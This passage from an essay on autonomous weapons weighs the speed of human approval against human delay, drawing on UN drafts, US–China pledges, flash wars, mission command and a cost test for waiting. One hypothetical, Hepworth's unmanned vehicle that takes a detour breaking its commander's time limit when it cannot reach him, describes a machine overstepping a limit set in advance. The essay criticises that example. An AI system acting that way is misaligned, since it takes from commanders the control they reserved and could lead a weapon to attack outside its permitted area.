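The definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves a gap. The December draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Read literally, this would exclude any weapon whose operator pressed a button for each attack, however quickly. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing evening in September, the chair closed part of this gap by recording the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would presumably count, because it can also fire automatically. A weapon built so that it cannot fire until someone presses a button would still fall outside the definition, even if someone always pressed it within a second.

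The chair also distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. The rules discussed in Geneva would cover a weapon that picks its own targets from a category. They would probably cover the Russian drones sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since their software apparently looked for propane tanks, but probably not a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator marked. Decision-support systems such as Maven are not weapons in this sense. The rules would therefore not have applied to the strike on Minab, where people approved the target and the missiles flew to the place they were given.

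Quick approvals also weaken the accountability argument for human control. Panama's delegate said that human control matters partly because a court must be able to establish who is responsible for a war crime. Sri Lanka's delegate pointed out that criminal liability depends on what a person intended and knew. An officer who approves an attack in one second is named in the log but may know almost nothing about the target, so it would be hard to prove that the officer knowingly attacked civilians. The approval can also protect the people who designed the procedure, because the blame falls first on the officer who gave it.

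The Red Cross proposed a rule that depends much less on how much time the operator has. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, so a weapon that attacks buses needs a person to check what each one is doing. That check matters less for a tank, which is a military object whatever it is doing. The rule would confine autonomous weapons to targets where a longer human check usually adds least, and it would not restrict naval missile defence.

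Limiting which targets autonomous weapons may attack would not prevent every mistake, because software can still misidentify something as a permitted target, as the Patriot missile system's did with a Tornado jet. The ban on targeting people would also hurt an army that is short of infantry and wants drones to attack enemy soldiers where jamming cuts the radio link. The experts' draft of December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the draft that went to the September meeting did not include the Red Cross's narrower version.

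A treaty could set a minimum time for each approval, but no single minimum would suit both a warship and a planning staff, and more time alone would not have exposed the outdated entry behind the Minab strike. A requirement to consult a second, independent source before attacking a fixed site might have exposed it, and the consultation would in practice take longer than one second. The December draft contained no such requirement.

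### What the American and Chinese leaders have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The statement rules out a system like the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, if it could launch without a person's order. It still allows launch on warning and the use of AI to interpret the warning, and a president could comply with it by approving retaliation one second after a computer recommended it.

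Two years later, Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent did not make clear whether the governments had agreed on a written mechanism for carrying out the agreement, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

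The first of Bessent's two versions would cover every drone strike and every shot from a ship's defences, including the automatic modes that the US Navy already uses, so neither government is likely to have meant it literally. An officer could satisfy it by approving each attack in one second. The second version requires even less. Bessent explained it to mean that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and a leader could meet that condition by ordering a war once and letting software choose every target.

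## Whether human hesitation is a defect or a safeguard

In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, predicted something close to a war that a leader orders once and software then fights. The American Security Project, a think tank, quotes their definition of "hyperwar" as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, so that each decision cycle takes almost no time. Allen and Husain treat human delay as a weakness that a faster enemy will exploit, but other writers value it because it gives people a chance to notice a mistake or refuse an order.

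### The slower side loses

In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen argue that people can make only so many decisions before they tire and fall back on instinct. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it onto thousands of cheap computers. It could then direct a large group of sensors and weapons at once, massing them where the enemy is weak and dispersing them before reinforcements arrive. By repeating this, a small force could defeat a much larger one.

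Better software alone would not let officers keep up. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting almost to nothing, but that the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

Part of Husain and Allen's evidence is weak. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that a lack of glucose can make judges decide appeals wrongly. The best-known study of this effect was of Israeli parole hearings, and its critics found that the cases were not heard in random order. But the point that tired people make more mistakes hardly depends on that study.

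Decisions take up only part of the time in most kinds of fighting, which limits how much time removing human hesitation can save. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will not change how long missiles and aircraft take to cover a distance. He expects an exchange of missiles to last hours and even a lightning invasion to last days. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, an attack that would take 25 minutes with a five-minute decision to fire still takes about 20 with a one-second decision. The time saved may matter if the target is about to move. Scharre makes an exception for cyberspace, where he expects machines to take over much sooner.

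Winning each engagement faster may not win the war, as the United States found in Iran. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that wars between machines will be easier to start and harder to finish, because governments give in when people suffer, and losing machines does not hurt enough.

In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that keeping too much human control would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies, but that giving up too much too soon would put transparency and safety at risk. He also expected people to keep the decision to start a war. So he and his critics disagree mainly about how much of the fighting to hand over to machines, and how soon.

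### Fear, anger and the soldier who holds fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to human decisions because frightened or angry soldiers sometimes kill people unlawfully. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot would feel neither fear nor anger, and because it would not have to protect itself, it could hold fire when unsure of a target. It could also avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes, and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

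Arkin relies partly on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The question covered needless damage to property, hitting and kicking, so the 10 per cent figure does not measure unlawful killing. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The survey is good evidence that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it provides no evidence about how robots would behave.

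Arkin acknowledges that telling combatants from noncombatants is still an unsolved problem for robots. Thring's forecast failed because of the same problem, and a robot that cannot solve it will shoot noncombatants, such as farmers, even though it feels no anger.

A robot without fear or anger would also feel no reluctance to kill. Arkin cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 per cent of the American soldiers he asked about in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Other historians doubt that Marshall ever collected such figures. If he was even roughly right, hesitation saved many lives in that war, though a commander under attack would have seen it as a serious defect.

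Arkin's most convincing point supports delay. A robot can wait until someone shoots at it, because its owner loses only a machine. A remotely piloted drone can also wait while its radio link works, and a person still decides whether to fire. The benefit comes from moving the soldier out of danger, which does not require removing the soldier's judgment. Arkin replies that distance can numb operators to killing and that drone crews have committed abuses too. He later argued that the chance of reducing civilian casualties was a reason not to ban autonomous weapons outright.

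### People who can refuse

Hannah Arendt was concerned about orders that a ruler gives deliberately, which checking would not correct. In "On Violence" she distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which relies on weapons. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes her argument that even a ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and informers, and so must keep at least their support. Robot soldiers would end this dependence and might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased.

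Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But refusal works only if the ruler can't easily find someone else. In 1989, the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the government replaced him and sent the army in anyway. A ruler with robots would not need to find a replacement.

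Robots need people to build, program and repair them, and these people can refuse too. Roger Berkowitz, who wrote the Center's essay, accepts this objection to Arendt but thinks an electrician or programmer can justify such work far more easily than a soldier can justify shooting dissenters. A programmer can resign months before a massacre, without knowing that it will happen, but unlike a soldier has no chance to refuse on the day. Technicians would have more influence over a long campaign of repression, because the machines would keep breaking down.

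### Time for errors to surface

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre bases his case for delay on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious failures are rare but eventually inevitable in complex systems where one fault quickly leads to another. People can contain such failures if the system has enough slack, meaning time and freedom to respond between faults.

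The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps, and within 13 seconds several automatic safeguards had operated without correcting the underlying faults. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. They made some things worse in the meantime, but nobody died. A battery commander may have less than a minute to work out what is wrong with a missile system that behaves just as confusingly.

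Scharre adds that people tend to make different mistakes, while identical machines fail in the same way. If 100 operators at different sites each have a 2 per cent chance of misidentifying a certain kind of friendly aircraft, on average two of them will get it wrong. If 100 weapons run the same program and it cannot recognise that aircraft, all 100 may fire on it. After the Patriot accidents in 2003, people stopped the system before it could shoot down more aircraft. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot might have continued.

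However, an armed force can also train its people to make the same mistake. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the computer, so a second crew might well have fired on the Tornado too. Software is easier to correct, because once engineers find a fault they can fix it in every copy, whereas retraining hundreds of crews takes months.

Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* says that a century of psychological research shows that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. But the captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, and his crew still did both. The article also says that an autonomous system would have fired based on the data Petrov received in 1983. That claim is too strong. Scharre is more accurate in saying that the system would have done whatever its programmers had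 told it to do.

### Two fast forces and nobody to stop them

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, a program sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs reacted and drove prices down. Researchers have disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

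Scharre fears a "flash war" of the same kind. Suppose two rival navies send armed drones into the same strait. One drone swerves to avoid a collision, a drone on the other side classifies the swerve as an attack and fires, and the rest join in. Both sides could lose dozens of drones before an officer reads the first report. This could happen even if each navy's program works as designed, because the danger comes from how the two programs interact, and neither navy can test its program against the other's.

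Competition may push both sides to remove human delay even if neither wants to. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions. Scharre says he does not know how anyone could limit the speed of warfare in practice.

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly. Defense One (2015) suggested that a person in the loop could do the same for autonomous weapons, as a "human circuit breaker". But as CNAS (2018) pointed out, battlefields have no such fail-safes. A navy can stop its own drones, but it can't stop the enemy's the way a regulator can stop every trader at once.

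The comparison with the stock market is imperfect in other ways. A flash war would be much worse in one respect, because losses such as a sunk ship could not be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash. However, trading programs deal with one another all day, while the weapons of hostile states meet less often and take time to move. A flash war therefore seems most likely in cyberspace, or where armed machines from both sides patrol close together.

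The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed circuit breakers for military AI that would impose limits automatically once a conflict passed a set intensity. An enemy could exploit this by attacking hard enough to trigger the limits and slow the defender down. The proposal would be safer if the limits applied only to counter-attacks. A ship could then keep shooting down missiles automatically, but its computer would need an officer's approval to fire at the base that launched them.

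Keeping people in the decision may not prevent a flash war. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China exchange limited nuclear strikes even though neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story doesn't prove this would happen, but leaders could plausibly escalate very quickly by approving whatever their software recommends.

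### Aims and limits set in advance

Hepworth and colleagues propose a compromise they call meaningful human command. The commander sets the mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve that result. They adapted this from mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose the method. They argue that direct control wastes the machine's speed and is vulnerable to enemy jamming of the link. In an earlier version of the idea, the commander's instructions were compared to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves.

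They illustrate the concept with an imaginary unmanned vehicle taking an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden. The commander also tells it to report, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

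Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show, but the commander had wanted to be consulted in exactly this situation. Exceeding a time limit by two percentage points on the way to a hospital does little harm, but a weapon that relaxed its limits in the same way might attack a vehicle outside the area it was allowed to search.

The main objection to setting limits in advance is that nobody can foresee enough of what happens in a war. Licklider gave this as a reason for keeping people involved, and DARPA's radar example illustrated it. Scharre points out that an officer can follow an instruction as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war" by judging what it means in the circumstances, but he is not sure an AI system could. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the fog of war makes it harder for machines to follow a commander's intent.

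They could reply that human subordinates also lose contact and face events that their orders did not cover. Armies accept that risk because they train officers for years and trust them to recognise when an order no longer makes sense. With machines, a commander could reduce the risk by setting absolute limits, such as on the kind of target and the area, and requiring the weapon to stop if it cannot continue within them. The enemy could then stop some attacks by jamming the link, as with Thring's walking bomb. The compromise therefore works best when little can change after the last human decision, as in naval missile defence.

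### A test for waiting

A simple calculation shows when it is worth delaying an attack to check an alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, and *q* the chance that waiting exposes the mistake if the alarm is false. Let *W* be the harm from a mistaken attack, and *D* the added harm from waiting if the alarm is real. *D* includes the risk that the check leads people to dismiss a real attack.

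If the alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, waiting prevents a wrong attack with probability *q*, so it saves *qW* on average. If the alarm is real, waiting costs *D*. It therefore pays to wait when:

(1 − *p*)*qW* > *pD*

This example of a nuclear warning uses invented numbers. Officers put the chance of a real attack at 5 per cent, and a few more minutes would give them a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false alarm. An accidental nuclear war counts as a harm of 100. If the attack is real, waiting means losing the missiles in their silos, a harm of 10, but submarines can still retaliate. Waiting therefore prevents an expected harm of 0.95 × 0.9 × 100, or 85.5, and adds an expected harm of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, so it is far better than launching at once. According to Scharre, Petrov later said he had thought the odds were 50/50. At those odds, waiting would still prevent an expected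 harm of 45 and add only 5. With these harm values and the same chance of exposing a false alarm, launching at once makes sense only if the officers are more than 90 per cent sure the attack is real.

Suppose a missile is approaching a ship and a hit would do 100 units of harm. In the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile, the ship lost its second shot by waiting, which raised the chance of a hit from 9 to 30 per cent, so *D* is 21. Suppose also that the alarm is 90 per cent likely to be real, that a few more seconds with the same radar have only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a mistake, and that a wrong shot, which might hit a friendly aircraft, would do 50 units of harm. The left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 50, or 0.5, and the right side is 0.9 × 21, or 18.9, so the ship should fire at once. Doubling the harm from a wrong shot would not change this, because the crew can learn so little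 by waiting.

The test does not account for the enemy's reaction. An enemy who knows that a country always waits can send decoys to use up the time, or may be more willing to attack. Fast responses can also make a real attack more likely, because a government that believes its rival will launch on warning has more reason to strike first in a crisis.

The test also leaves out moral limits. It doesn't specify whose losses count, so a commander who cares little about foreign civilians can set *W* close to zero and almost always find a reason to fire. Some acts are wrong whatever the result of the calculation, such as a patrol shooting its prisoners because guarding them is dangerous. These omissions strengthen Arendt's argument, because soldiers who have to carry out an order can judge the harm of a wrong attack for themselves, and may value the victims' lives more than their commander does.

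### The cases compared

The table applies the test to the main cases. The entries are rough judgments based on what people could have known at the time.

| Case | Chance that the alarm was real | What waiting could reveal | Cost of a wrong attack | Added loss from waiting if real | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warnings, 1979–83 | Low | Data from other sensors | Nuclear war | Part of the nuclear force | Wait |
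| Sea-skimming missile | High | Very little | Usually small | The chance of a second shot | Fire |
| Vincennes and the airliner | Uncertain | The true altitude, if someone looked | 290 lives | A greater risk to the ship | Check, then decide |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Doubtful | A change in the flight path | Two lives | Possibly the battery and its crew | Probably wait |
| School in Minab | High, according to the database | A newer picture of the site | More than 150 lives | Almost nothing | Wait |

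On the Vincennes, *q* was close to zero while nobody looked at the altitude on the console, and the crew's estimate of *p* was rising. The test can't correct for this, because people who are sure a false alarm is real will enter a high *p*, and the formula will then favor firing.

The Tornado is the hardest case to judge. The Patriot crew would have risked their own lives by waiting, and a wrong shot would do about as much harm as a hit on the battery. Whether they should have waited therefore depends mainly on *p*, the probability that the target was hostile. If the Army had told the crew how few missiles of the type the computer reported Iraq was likely to have, they could have known that *p* was low, and the need to wait would have been clearer.

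Minab is a much easier case. Suppose the planners were 99 per cent sure that the site was still military, and a new picture had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a mistake. If the harm from a wrong strike is 100 and the harm from a few hours' delay is 0.1, waiting would prevent an expected harm of 0.9 and cause a harm of 0.1, so they should still have waited. Planners who are 99 per cent sure of each target should also expect to be wrong on ten targets in every 1,000.

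The test works poorly for a drone that has lost its radio link, because its operator can no longer use the extra time. The operator has to decide before launch whether to send a weapon that may soon be impossible to recall. On an empty supply road, the harm from a mistake may be small enough to justify the launch, but over a city it rarely will be.

### Buying time without automating the decision

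Forces that can survive a first strike, like the delayed-response weapons that RAND's war-prevention panel wanted, make waiting less harmful by reducing *D*. If the country in the nuclear example had no submarines and would lose its whole force by waiting, *D* would be 100 instead of 10. The country would then have reason to launch once it was about 47 per cent sure of an attack, instead of 90 per cent.

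Such forces help only if leaders trust them to survive. Scharre thinks AI is very unlikely to let a country find and destroy all of an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines. But he worries that governments may fear this anyway and respond by building more weapons or preparing to launch sooner. Submarines are also expensive, so the countries that most need extra time may not be able to afford them.

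For a ship, earlier detection helps more. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,600 metres could in principle detect a missile flying 4 metres above the sea from about 254 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile would take nearly five minutes to reach the ship, compared with less than half a minute from the ship's own horizon. The crew would have time to identify it, consult the captain and perhaps fire more than once. But the aircraft has to be in the air at the right moment, and an enemy will try to shoot it down first.

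People can also take reversible steps, as the bomber crews did when they started their engines in June 1980. A ship can release decoys or turn away while its officers check a track. If the alarm proves false, they have wasted some fuel and a few decoys.

Software can help with the checking. Scharre would not trust AI to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack, because nobody has data on real ones. His example is VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet computer system meant to predict an American surprise attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so they supplied worthless reports. Scharre suggests giving an AI system the opposite task of making the best case that an alarm is false. It might check whether someone had loaded a training tape, or whether another country had launched a research rocket. This would raise *q* and leave the decision with people. Officers would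 still need to check its answers, because it could also make a persuasive case that a real attack was a false alarm.

A telephone call to the other side is of limited use for checking whether it has launched missiles. Scharre notes that Soviet officers could have used the hotline to Washington in 1983, but that a denial would have meant little, because a government that had launched its missiles would also have denied it. Data from the other side's sensors would be harder to fake. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share launch data at a joint centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.
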